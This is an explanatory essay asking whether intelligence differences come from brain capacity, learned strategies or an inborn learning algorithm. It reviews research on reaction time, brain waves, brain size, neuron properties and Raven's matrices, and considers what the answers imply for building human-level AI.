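# Is general intelligence mainly hardware capacity or learned strategy, and what does the answer mean for building human-level AI?

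## What does it mean to call intelligence hardware or software?

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Macmillan's *What Is Intelligence?*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, similarly defines intelligence as a mental potential for learning from experience, solving problems and coping with new situations. People differ a good deal in intelligence, and researchers dispute why. Perhaps those who solve problems that defeat everyone else have physically better brains, which are faster, larger or able to hold more at once. Or perhaps they have learned better ways of thinking, which others could learn too. Writers who compare the mind to a computer call the first explanation hardware and the second software.

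AI developers face a similar question. If intelligence is mostly hardware, building a machine as capable as a person mainly requires enough computing power. If it is mostly software, developers may already have enough computing power but lack the right program. Estimates of the brain's computing power help determine whether they have enough. But the answer for people need not hold for machines, and it is easy to assume that it does without noticing.

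### Capacity, learned strategy and learning algorithm

Describing intelligence takes more than the two categories of hardware and software. It takes three: capacity, learned strategies and the learning algorithm. Capacity is how much a brain or machine can process and hold, whatever it has learned. It includes speed, memory and the number of units working in parallel. For AI systems the nearest measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A learned strategy is a method for solving problems, such as long division, that someone acquires by teaching, practice or discovery and could in principle pass on. A learning algorithm is the built-in procedure by which a brain or machine turns experience into knowledge and strategies. Two children with equally quick brains might learn different amounts from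 the same lessons because one of them draws more from each example.

The learning algorithm makes the choice between hardware and software misleading. In a person, it looks like hardware because it is inborn and cannot be taught. But an AI developer would have to write it as software, and extra chips alone would not supply it. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, whether hardware meant the same as genetic influence. Deutsch replied that software can be genetic too, which only means that it is there at the beginning. A heritable trait, one in which some of the differences within a population go with genetic differences, is therefore not necessarily a hardware trait.

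Machine-learning research offers an analogy for how such a procedure could become inborn. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) starts from inductive bias, which is everything apart from the data that influences what a learner concludes. A newborn gazelle that can run within hours has a strong inductive bias. In metalearning, a program learns a good bias by practising on many tasks. One version gives a neural network starting settings θ. In an inner loop, the network takes one step of learning on each task t, φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ), where Lₜ measures its error on that task, the gradient ∇Lₜ(θ) shows how the error changes as the settings change, and α sets the size of the step. An outer loop then adjusts θ to minimise the total error after the step, which is the sum of Lₜ(φₜ) over all tasks. In Griffiths's analogy, evolution corresponds to the outer loop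 and a lifetime of learning to the inner one. A person born with a better θ would need fewer examples than someone else with the same speed and memory, but the analogy does not establish that people differ much in their θ.

Griffiths argues that human intelligence is shaped by limits on time, computation and communication. A lifetime holds well under a million hours of experience, so people need a bias that lets them learn from little. Each person has only one brain, so people look for methods that need less computation. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people use teaching, writing and institutions to accumulate what individuals find out. AI systems escape all three limits to some degree. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what a person would say in 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Developers can add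 processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another. A limit that shapes human thinking may therefore not be what holds back a machine.

### What the tests measure

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and shape puzzles. The statistical factor that summarises this tendency is called the general factor, or g. The intelligence researcher Richard Haier said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that g accounts for around half of the variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) in a varied set of tests.

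Research on intelligence often reports the correlation, r, and its square, r². The correlation shows how closely two measures go together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one, with negative values when one falls as the other rises. Its square is the share of variance that the two have in common. If scores in arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.5, r² is 0.25, so they share a quarter of their variance. Modest correlations account for little of the variance. An r of 0.3, for example, leaves 91% of it unaccounted for.

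Psychologists also separate fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, such as knowing what "frugal" means. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) points to Raven's matrices as a good measure of fluid intelligence. The test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the piece that completes it.

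Working memory capacity is how much a person can keep in mind and use at once. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gives the example that anyone can repeat a sentence of four to six words a second after hearing it, but people struggle when the sentence is long and convoluted. Capacity is usually measured in chunks, which are groups of items stored in memory as one familiar unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are a single chunk to someone who knows the date. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* gives the standard figures for short-term storage as about seven chunks, or three to four objects for visual material, and adds that the amount retained also varies with expertise. So even this most hardware-like measure partly reflects learning.

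None of these measures identifies a cause. A general factor would appear if some brains were faster at everything, but also if some people had learned a few methods that help almost everywhere, or had a learning algorithm that worked well in every subject.

### Perkins's three intelligences and Stanovich's mindware

Psychologists drew versions of this contrast well before the current interest in AI. In *Thinking Frames*, David Perkins (1986) sorted theories of intelligence into three kinds and combined them in a deliberately loose equation, "Intelligence = Power + Tactics + Content". Power is neurological efficiency, the brain's "original equipment". Tactics are general methods for using one's mind, and content is knowledge of a particular field. Perkins admitted that there is no sharp line between tactics and content, since people learn both.

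By 1995 Perkins had renamed the parts neural, experiential and reflective intelligence, and *Get Smart* (Viadero, 1995) reports his comparison for each. He likened neural intelligence to a weight lifter, strong through genetics, nutrition and exercise, experiential intelligence to a cook with recipes from years in the kitchen, and reflective intelligence to an army general who knows where to send the troops. Perkins thought reflective intelligence had the most room for improvement. He cited a Venezuelan programme that taught thinking skills, where 450 seventh-graders consistently outscored pupils who had not taken the lessons, though he conceded that gains from such projects had been undramatic and sometimes short-lived. The hard test for any such project is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that the learners did not practise.

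Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, borrowed the word "mindware" from Perkins for the rules, procedures and strategies that a person must retrieve from memory to think rationally. His Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought* gives an example of a gap in mindware. One person in 1,000 carries a virus, and a test always detects it but also comes up positive for 5% of people who don't have it. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most commonly answer 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, or one in 51, because 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones. Thinking faster doesn't help a person who hasn't learned to take the base rate into account.

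Perkins stretched the word intelligence to cover learned methods, while Stanovich wanted to keep it narrow, so part of their disagreement is about a word. In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), he described fluid intelligence as an index of the computational power of what he calls the algorithmic mind, and he assigned thinking dispositions to a separate "reflective mind". Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and mindware, or learned reasoning tools, at 0.25 to 0.35, which squares to between 6% and 12% of the variance. That is good evidence that learned tools matter to reasoning in ways IQ tests miss, but the correlation is too weak for these tools to explain much of why people differ on IQ tests. It doesn't settle whether other strategies, closer to the test puzzles themselves, explain those differences.

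Neither scheme treats the learning algorithm as a separate category. It would fall under Perkins's power and Stanovich's algorithmic mind. This matters a great deal to an AI developer but hardly at all to a teacher, since lessons do little to change either raw speed or an inborn way of learning.

### When a method beats speed, and when it cannot

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in sequence takes 999,999 additions. The pairing method matches 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999, and so on, which gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, for a total of 500,000,500,000. In general, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, which takes three operations to calculate: add one, multiply, and halve.

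If the person adding in sequence worked a thousand times faster, the job would take as long as about 1,000 ordinary additions, which is still over 300 times as long as using the formula. The faster person would win on sums of up to about 3,000 numbers. Beyond that, the formula wins by a growing margin, because a longer list requires more additions but the formula always takes three steps.

However, this example favors learned strategy because the numbers follow a pattern. Even then, someone had to discover the formula. A million unrelated shop receipts have no such pattern, so every receipt has to be added, and the thousandfold adder finishes a thousand times faster.

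Griffiths gives an example that lies between these. Researchers have used computers to show that a Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and have to be stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but the few dozen to few hundred sequences they memorise take up far less space and fit in a booklet. On this account, much of what looks like the essence of intelligence, such as breaking a task into subgoals, is a way of coping with scarce computation.

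Memory can set a stricter limit than speed. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate up to two things to one another in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways around this limit. A person can split the task into parts and do them in turn, or recode several variables as one chunk. For example, speed is distance divided by time, which involves three variables, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single value. The driver cannot work out from the dial alone how speed would change if the distance or time changed.

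Some problems can't be simplified by splitting them into parts or combining variables, because either step loses the interactions that matter. For example, a medicine's effect might depend on the dose, the influence of dose might vary with age, and that variation might itself depend on body weight, diet and a second medicine. A person who can hold only four related items in mind can't grasp the whole pattern at once, whatever mental strategy they use. A table on paper or a computer program can still give the right prescription, but only because it adds capacity from outside the head.

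### The universality argument

For Deutsch, that outside help settles the question. He argues that a brain is a general-purpose computer, and that any such computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. People therefore cannot differ in which programs they are able to run, only in which programs they have and in how much speed and memory they have to run them. He told Patel that technology can extend both speed and memory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, reproduces a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he cites Einstein's remark that his pencil and he were cleverer than he was alone.

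Patel tested the argument against the 21% to 24% of American adults whom a literacy survey placed in its lowest band, people who may be unable to total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that for so large a group the cause is "definitely software", since hardware would explain only people who had brain defects or had used up all their speed and memory. That conclusion doesn't follow, because his own premises allow speed and memory to vary among healthy brains, and small differences could determine how much a person learns in twelve years of school.

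The deeper weakness is that being able to run a program does not mean being able to learn it. A participant in the forum discussion observes that a kindergarten child could carry out the symbol-shuffling of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, without knowing what it was for, and could not work the rules out again after forgetting them. People also cannot wipe their brains and load new contents, as they can with a computer. They have to learn everything through their own learning algorithm, at the rate it allows. Another participant defends Deutsch by pointing out, correctly, that he never equates computing with explaining. He bases his claim that people can understand anything explicable on a further argument, that to posit truths forever beyond us is to appeal to the supernatural. But even if he is right about what people could understand given unlimited time, success on intelligence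 tests and unsolved problems depends on what they can understand in the time they have.

### Can software be separated from hardware at all?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues against the distinction between intelligence as hardware and intelligence as software. Software has no behaviour until some hardware runs it, so he argues that calling a program intelligent repeats Descartes's mistake of treating the mind as a separate substance that steers the body. He represents a program acting in the world as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ the machine that interprets it and f₃ the world. Success depends on the program as the machine interprets it, f₂(f₁), and not on the program alone.

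His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours the shortest programs consistent with what it has observed. Theorists once considered it an upper bound on intelligence, but the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If the agent only predicts a sequence, switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. That limit no longer holds if the agent also acts, and AIXI is then the most intelligent agent only if intelligence is measured using the same machine that AIXI uses.

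The summation example has the same dependence. The formula takes three operations on a machine that multiplies in one step. On a machine that has to multiply by adding, summing the 500,000 pairs one at a time takes 499,999 additions, so the formula saves only half the work, and the machine that adds a thousand times faster finishes well ahead. Multiplying by repeated doubling reduces this to about two dozen additions on the same slower machine.

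Bennett is right that no program has a fixed worth, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of intelligence in general is software. But we can still hold the machine constant and change the program, or the reverse, and see which makes the greater difference. Bennett also infers that general AI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed, but that inference depends on his own formal definition of intelligence as well as the objection. In brains, learning physically changes the connections between neurons, so a learned strategy is as physical as a fast nerve fibre. Capacity, unlike strategy, does not depend on what the person has learned.

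### Three candidate answers

Intelligence may depend mainly on hardware capacity. If so, measures of speed, brain size and working memory should correlate closely with intelligence, and training should improve people's performance on the tasks they practise but not much on others. If machines resemble people in this, AI developers mainly need more compute to reach human-level AI.

If learned strategy matters most, reasoning scores should rise with teaching and familiarity, and exceptional performers should be using methods that ordinary people can learn. Similarly, better training could bring large gains in AI on existing machines.

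The remaining candidate is the learning algorithm. In *Attention is all we have*, the mathematician Bessis favours learned mental habits as the explanation and ridicules the idea that John von Neumann, the computing pioneer, had a brain that worked like a faster processor. Yet he grants that some people could be born with substantially better learning mechanisms, which would build a superior network of connections over the years. People with equal capacity and schooling would then still come to differ in ability. The advantage would run in families and resist training, just as an advantage in capacity would, so researchers cannot distinguish the two from most human data. In AI, more chips would address a lack of capacity, but a poor learning algorithm would need a new program.

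## Do more intelligent people have faster or larger brains?

If capacity explains why people differ in intelligence, those who score higher should have faster or larger brains. The mental speed theory, whose best-known defenders include the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Timothy Salthouse, holds that some people are more intelligent because they carry out simple mental operations faster. That would explain the general factor, since every kind of mental test requires many such operations.

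Speed could also determine whether someone can solve a problem at all. A person doing a long calculation in their head has to remember the early results while working out the later ones. A faster thinker can finish before the early results fade from memory.

*Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive* (Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) compares mental speed in this theory to a computer's clock speed, which helps determine how many operations its processor performs per second. The researchers doubt the theory, but their comparison is useful for testing it. A faster clock speeds up everything a processor does, so a faster brain should be quicker at every stage of a task.

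### How the speed tests work

In a choice reaction time task, a person presses one button for a red square and another for a blue one, as quickly as possible. The time between the square appearing and the press includes seeing the colour, choosing the button and moving the finger. Some researchers therefore separate decision time from movement time.

Inspection time tasks don't require a quick movement. Two vertical lines of different lengths flash on a screen, and a pattern called a mask then covers them so that the person can't keep studying them. The person says which line was longer, taking as long as they like to answer. The difference in length is obvious to anyone who sees the lines for long enough, but people differ in how long they need to see them to answer accurately.

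In the version that Tsukahara and colleagues used, the lines first appeared for 750 milliseconds. The computer shortened the next display by 67 milliseconds after each correct answer and lengthened it by 201 after each mistake. These steps became smaller as the task went on, but the increase after a mistake was always three times the decrease after a correct answer. The display time therefore settled where the person gave about three correct answers for every mistake, which means they were right about three-quarters of the time. This display time is the person's inspection time, and it averaged 117 milliseconds in the study.

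### How closely speed and intelligence go together

In 1976 Nettelbeck and Lally reported a correlation of about −.90 between inspection time and IQ, which means the two shared 81% of their variance. The correlation is negative because people with higher scores need less time. But the early studies had few participants and an artificially wide range of ability, both of which probably inflated the figure.

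Later meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found a correlation of about −.3, or 9% of the variance. Researchers estimate that it would be about −.5, or 25%, if the tests were perfectly reliable and the samples representative. Many early studies of choice reaction time found correlations of −.30 to −.40, or 9% to 16% of the variance. Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023) conclude in *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?* that speed tests and intelligence tests typically share up to 10% of their variance.

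They also report that the share rises to between 20% and 50% when researchers use a broad battery of reaction time tasks instead of one. Much of this rise is simple statistics. Each task has its own quirks, such as how well someone tells red from blue, and these partly cancel out in an average. If each of k tasks correlates at r with intelligence and the tasks correlate at ρ with one another, their average correlates with intelligence at

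r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If each task correlates 0.3 with intelligence and 0.3 with every other task, one task shares 9% of its variance with intelligence, while the average of ten shares 24%. This increase doesn't require any individual task to be a better measure. But a broad battery also starts to resemble an intelligence test, because doing well on it requires understanding and following many different sets of instructions. Some of the extra shared variance may therefore have little to do with speed.

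Timing brain waves gives even larger figures. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes after a person sees something, and averaging over many trials reveals a regular series of waves. One of them, the P3, arrives after about 300 milliseconds, as people make decisions and update working memory. Schubert's team timed the P3 and two earlier waves, the P2 and N2, in 134 people who did three simple tasks, and reported in 2017 that the timing accounted for about 80% of the variance in general intelligence.

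The team itself suspected that its correlation of −.89 was too high. In a survey of 345 meta-analytic results on individual differences, only 12% of the correlations reached .50. When the team repeated the work with 148 new participants, it got correlations between −.49 and −.78, depending on how it processed the recordings. These correlations account for 24% to 61% of the variance, with an average of 35%. The processing method matters a great deal, because the timings that different methods extracted from the same recordings shared only about 27% of their variance.

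The 35% is also an estimate with measurement error removed. About half of the variation in the raw wave timings was error, and only about half of the rest was related to ability. The link does not appear in every task. *The Relationship Between Intelligence, Working Memory Capacity and Information Processing Speed*, a preprint with 141 participants, reports no significant relation between intelligence and the timing of late brain waves while participants took items into working memory.

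### Which stages are faster

More intelligent people are faster at only some stages of a response, whereas a brain that was faster overall would be faster at every stage. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) reviews two ways of separating the stages, one of which is to compare early brain waves with late ones. In the 2017 experiment, more intelligent people had earlier P2, N2 and P3 waves, but their P1 and N1 waves, which reflect initial visual processing, came no earlier.

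The other is the diffusion model, in which evidence for a choice builds up until it crosses a threshold. In each short interval dt, the evidence changes by v·dt plus random noise, where v is the drift rate. Reaction time is the time the evidence takes to reach the threshold plus the time needed to see the stimulus and move the finger. Several studies found correlations of .60 to .90 between drift rate and intelligence, which means the two shared 36% to 81% of their variance. More intelligent people showed no such advantage in seeing the stimulus or moving.

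These correlations are impressive, but drift rate isn't a pure measure of speed. It depends on how hard the person finds the task, so a high drift rate may partly reflect ability itself. Someone with a clearer idea of what to look for will also gather useful evidence faster.

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, found that people with higher intelligence scores took longer over difficult problems. They might have taken each step faster but needed more steps before answering, so the finding does not refute the mental speed theory. It does show that total thinking time is a poor guide to ability when a problem is hard enough that checking helps.

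### Making people faster with nicotine

None of these correlations can establish that speed causes intelligence. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does by speeding people up. They gave the same volunteers nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. The volunteers took intelligence tests and did a memory task in which they compared a new item with a short list they had just seen.

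*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports the experiment's results for 47 participants. Nicotine shortened reaction times (p = .026) and made the P3 wave arrive earlier (p = .010), but had no significant effect on intelligence test performance (p = .078). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nicotine had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

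The team's conclusion that the results contradict theories in which speed causes intelligence is too strong. The p-value of .078 is just above the usual threshold, and the estimated effect on the intelligence test, 5% of the variance, was not far below the 8% for reaction times.

The effect the theory predicts would also have been hard to detect in this experiment. Suppose nicotine made people faster by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average), and a standard deviation of speed corresponds to half a standard deviation of intelligence. Intelligence would then rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points, which a study of 47 people could easily miss. And a few hours of faster thinking cannot reproduce the effects of having learned faster since childhood.

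Schubert and her colleagues suspect that the structure of the brain produces both speed and intelligence. White matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that link brain regions, is a plausible candidate because wider and better insulated fibres carry signals faster. But some of the studies that Schubert and Frischkorn cite for this idea followed children over time and suggest that speed does play a causal role. In these studies, better white matter seems to lead to faster processing, which leads to greater working memory capacity and then to better reasoning. The studies are only observational, and the link between white matter and speed can be weak. *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics* reports a correlation of −.18 between white matter and average reaction time, or about 3% of the variance.

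### Speed or attention?

People's slowest reaction times predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones. Larson and Alderton discovered this pattern, now called the worst performance rule, by sorting each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest and correlating each group of times with intelligence. The correlations grew steadily stronger from the fastest group to the slowest. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* cites a meta-analysis of 23 datasets, with 3,767 participants, that supports the rule. However, Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*, note a proposal to rename it, because average times seem to predict ability about as well as the worst ones, and only the best times predict it less well.

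One explanation is that attention sometimes wanders. According to *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)*, less able people have longer lapses of attention, which produce very slow reactions. When they are attending as the signal appears, they can respond as quickly as anyone else. That would be hard to explain by a slower clock, which should delay every response. But the rule also fits the diffusion model. When evidence builds up slowly (a low drift rate), random noise can delay a decision for a long time, so the slowest reactions lengthen most.

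Tsukahara and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly, in 293 people aged 18 to 35. They measured attention control, the ability to focus on a task and stay focused. In one test, a star flashes on one side of the screen and a letter then appears briefly on the other side, so anyone who can't resist looking at the star is likely to miss the letter. Attention control correlated with fluid intelligence at .67, accounting for 45% of the variance, while inspection time correlated at only .38, accounting for 14%. Once the researchers controlled for attention control and the other speed tests, inspection time had no significant link with fluid intelligence.

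One objection is that many attention tests are also speed tests. Several tests in this study scored people by the shortest deadline they could meet, and attention control correlated at .72 with reaction speed. Schubert and Frischkorn point out that average scores on such tests have turned out to reflect mostly general processing speed. Tsukahara and colleagues reply that attention control and inspection time still correlated at .64 after they removed what both shared with fluid intelligence, working memory and the other speed tests.

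They also asked people to watch an empty spot on the screen for up to 12 seconds and then identify a letter that flashed there. Accuracy fell as the wait grew longer, but less in people with short inspection times. People who were fast on the other speed tests had no such advantage. This is the best evidence that inspection time partly measures sustained attention, but it is fragile because the effect disappeared when the researchers analysed the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage correct.

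In *Processing speed and executive attention as causes of intelligence*, Mashburn, Barnett and Engle (2024) argue from a wider review that attention is more fundamental than processing speed. The data so far are correlational, and Tsukahara and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from theirs. Even if attention does explain the link, that would not make intelligence a learned strategy, since a person might concentrate well because of how their brain is built or because they have learned to. The attention studies do undermine the assumption that inspection time directly measures the brain's processing speed.

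### Brain size

Brain volume is easier to interpret than reaction time because people can't change it by concentrating. A larger brain might contain more neurons and so process more at once. The first study to measure brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation with IQ of .51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variance in IQ. The estimate fell as evidence accumulated, to .33 in a 2005 meta-analysis and .24 in a 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, which had 6,778 participants.

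In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues then pooled 194 samples with over 26,000 participants. They again found a correlation of .24 between brain size and intelligence, which is about 6% of the variance. When they ran the analysis in many other defensible ways, the correlations ranged from .10 to .37, and three-quarters were no higher than .26. Selective publication of striking results had somewhat inflated the average.

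A correlation of .24 means that someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average has an expected IQ 3.6 points above average. Brain volume is of little use for judging an individual's intelligence, because IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population and would still have one of about 14.6 among people with the same brain volume.

Brain size and intelligence could be correlated without size having any effect, for example if richer families had both better nutrition and better schools. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of .18 in a sample of 1,022 people. In another sample of 2,698 people, the correlation for head circumference was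 .19. Earlier sibling studies had found no such link, but each had fewer than 100 participants.

Genetic data provide a further test. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, report this asymmetry. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 151, or 62%, affected brain volume in the same direction, when chance alone would produce about half.

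Together, the sibling and genetic results make it likely that something about brain size affects intelligence. But Lee and Morris caution that the genetic pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants, and suggest that volume may only correlate with the real cause, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions. Sex differences are also evidence against volume itself being the cause. Men have larger brains on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that the sexes differ very little, if at all, in average intelligence.

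### The size and speed of single neurons

Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy tissue to treat epilepsy or tumours deep in the brain. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) studied such tissue in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*. It came from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, in 46 patients who had taken IQ tests before surgery. The researchers kept slices alive long enough to record from individual neurons, and traced their dendrites, the branches that receive signals.

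In 25 patients, total dendrite length correlated with IQ at .51, accounting for 26% of the variance. In 31 patients, the researchers measured how steeply the voltage rose when a neuron fired. The steepness of the first spike correlated with IQ at .41, and the steepness of spikes during rapid firing correlated at .46, accounting for 21% of the variance. Spikes became somewhat less steep in all neurons with repeated firing, but in patients with IQs above 100 the later spikes kept 84% of their initial steepness, compared with 74% in the others.

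Computer simulations of the traced neurons suggested why size might matter. Neurons with the longest dendrites could time their spikes to follow inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200. Size and speed may therefore be connected in individual neurons, so it would be a mistake to add their shares of the variance as if they were separate causes.

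These correlations are far higher than those for whole brains, but they come from only 25 people. With so small a sample, a correlation of .51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .14 to .75, or 2% to 57% of the variance. The typical patient contributed only two or three neurons. The patients were also ill, although the researchers found no sign that age or the course of the illness affected the neurons they measured. The direction of cause is unclear too, since dendrites can grow with experience. According to *What single neurons can tell us*, a commentary on the study, the properties of neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ even if the results are taken at face value.

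### People differ far less than computers do

Tsukahara and colleagues measured an average choice reaction time of 334 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 53. Someone two standard deviations faster than average would take 228 milliseconds and someone two standard deviations slower would take 440, so the faster person is not quite twice as fast. Inspection times vary more, from 69 to 164 milliseconds within one standard deviation of the average, a ratio of 2.4. The brain's own rhythms vary less. *Rapid adaptation of predictive models during language comprehension* gives a range of about 9 to 11.5 cycles a second in young adults for the alpha rhythm, the dominant rhythm of the resting brain. Most people in the reaction-time sample had attended college, so the whole population probably varies somewhat more in reaction speed, but not by orders of magnitude.

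Computers do differ by orders of magnitude. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, could perform about 160 million arithmetic operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip, which AI developers began using in 2022, can perform around a million billion, about six million times as many, though with less precision.

This difference in range limits what the human correlations can show. In a collection of computers whose speeds differed by at most a factor of two, software would account for most of the differences in what they could do. Speed would account for much more if the collection included both a Cray-1 and a modern data centre. Similarly, the weak link between speed and intelligence in people shows only that their small differences in speed explain little of their differences in intelligence. It is not evidence that AI developers would gain little from a thousand times more compute.

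### Are the measures too crude?

Speed on a single test is associated with about a tenth of the variation in intelligence, and brain volume with about a twentieth. The best estimates from brain waves put speed's share at about a third, but they include any contribution from attention, and nobody has shown that the whole link is causal. On present evidence, raw speed and brain size probably cause well under a third of the differences in intelligence among people. Capacity in this narrow sense therefore matters, but is unlikely to be the main explanation.

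A defender of the hardware view can reply that these measures are crude. We can learn little about billions of neurons from how quickly someone presses a button, and nothing about a brain's wiring from its volume. Computers' performance would also correlate poorly with processor speed and memory if we estimated speed only from the time taken to display a letter and memory only from the size of the case.

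Broad batteries produce stronger correlations than single tasks, and intelligence correlates more strongly with brain volume when it is measured with better tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a reanalysis in which the correlation with brain volume rose from .31 in healthy adults to as much as .39, or 15% of the variance, in studies with the best tests.

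But better research has also lowered the estimates. The correlation between intelligence and inspection time fell from −.90 to about −.5, even after correction, and the correlation with brain volume fell from .51 to .24. The UK Biobank study found a correlation of .276 with brain volume, using high-quality scans of 18,426 people. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* mentions another large study that found a correlation of only .19 between brain volume and fluid intelligence. If poor measurement had been hiding a very strong link with volume, good scans of so many people should have shown a stronger correlation.

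Better measurement could still uncover a larger role for other physical traits, such as the number of neurons or the way they connect, but not all of these would count as capacity. Lee and Morris suggest, for example, that genes could affect intelligence without changing brain size by making fine adjustments to synaptic plasticity, the process by which experience strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. That would be a difference in the learning algorithm. Every account accepts that intelligence has a physical basis, so the case for capacity has to rest on a measure of how much a brain can process or hold. The most promising measure available is working memory, which correlates with intelligence much more strongly than speed on a single task or brain volume does.

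## How much of a reasoning-test score is learned strategy?

Researchers usually measure fluid intelligence with matrix puzzles, so the link between working memory and intelligence is largely a link between working memory and success at one kind of puzzle. If people solve these puzzles with learned methods, a high score may depend less on capacity than it seems to.

### How people solve a matrix item

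A Raven's item is a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell empty and eight possible answers underneath. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) gives an easy example in which every cell contains a shape with lines through it. Each row has a diamond, a triangle and a square, in varying order. Each row also has one set of dark lines, one striped and one clear. The lines are vertical in the first row, horizontal in the second and oblique in the third. The third row still needs a square and a set of dark lines, so the answer is a square with dark oblique lines. A person who noticed the rule about shapes but missed the rules about lines might choose either of two wrong answers.

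Almost all the items in the advanced version of the test use five kinds of rule. A feature can stay the same along a row, or change in steps, as when one black square becomes two and then three. The figures in two cells can be added or subtracted to make the third. Three values of a feature can appear once each, like the three shapes above. Finally, an element can appear in two cells and be missing from the third.

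Harder items combine several rules and make it difficult to see which elements belong together. One contains rectangles, curves and straight lines, which the solver has to group by orientation. Following each type of figure across the row is the more obvious approach, but it doesn't reveal the rules. Across the row, the horizontal figures vary in number (one, two and three) and in shape (line, curve and rectangle). The vertical figures follow the same two rules.

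People approach such items with two main strategies. In constructive matching, they work out what the missing cell must contain and look for it among the answers. In response elimination, they discard answers that don't seem to fit, which takes less effort but is less accurate. *Intra-individual strategy shifts in Raven's matrices* (2020) reports that people in two samples of 100 turned increasingly to elimination as the items became harder. These shifts predicted 78% of the variance in accuracy between items, which doesn't mean that strategy explains 78% of the differences between people. A difficult item could also lead people to use elimination and separately cause more mistakes.

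Test designers can prevent people from solving items by elimination by not offering any complete answers. Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, used a version in which people build the answer from a set of 20 symbols. They cite evidence that such tests measure intelligence better, probably because nobody can use elimination.

### Finding rules and keeping track of them

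To see why some people solve more items than others, Carpenter and colleagues asked 12 students to think aloud as they worked on 34 items, and tracked their eye movements. The students made between 2 and 20 errors each, but they all worked in much the same way, comparing cells in pairs and finding one rule before starting on the next. They made more errors on items with more rules, and the number of rules accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates between items.

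The researchers also wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student and one that performed like the best. The better program could find more abstract rules and manage more goals at once. Finding abstract rules could partly be learned, since a person who has met a kind of rule before will recognise it more easily. Managing goals looks more like capacity, because the solver has to remember the rules already found while searching for the others.

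Carpenter's team used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to test the importance of goals in another 45 students. The player moves a pyramid of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the disks above it, and the largest of those has disks above it too. The player has to keep track of these unfinished goals throughout the puzzle, which takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, or 127 moves for seven.

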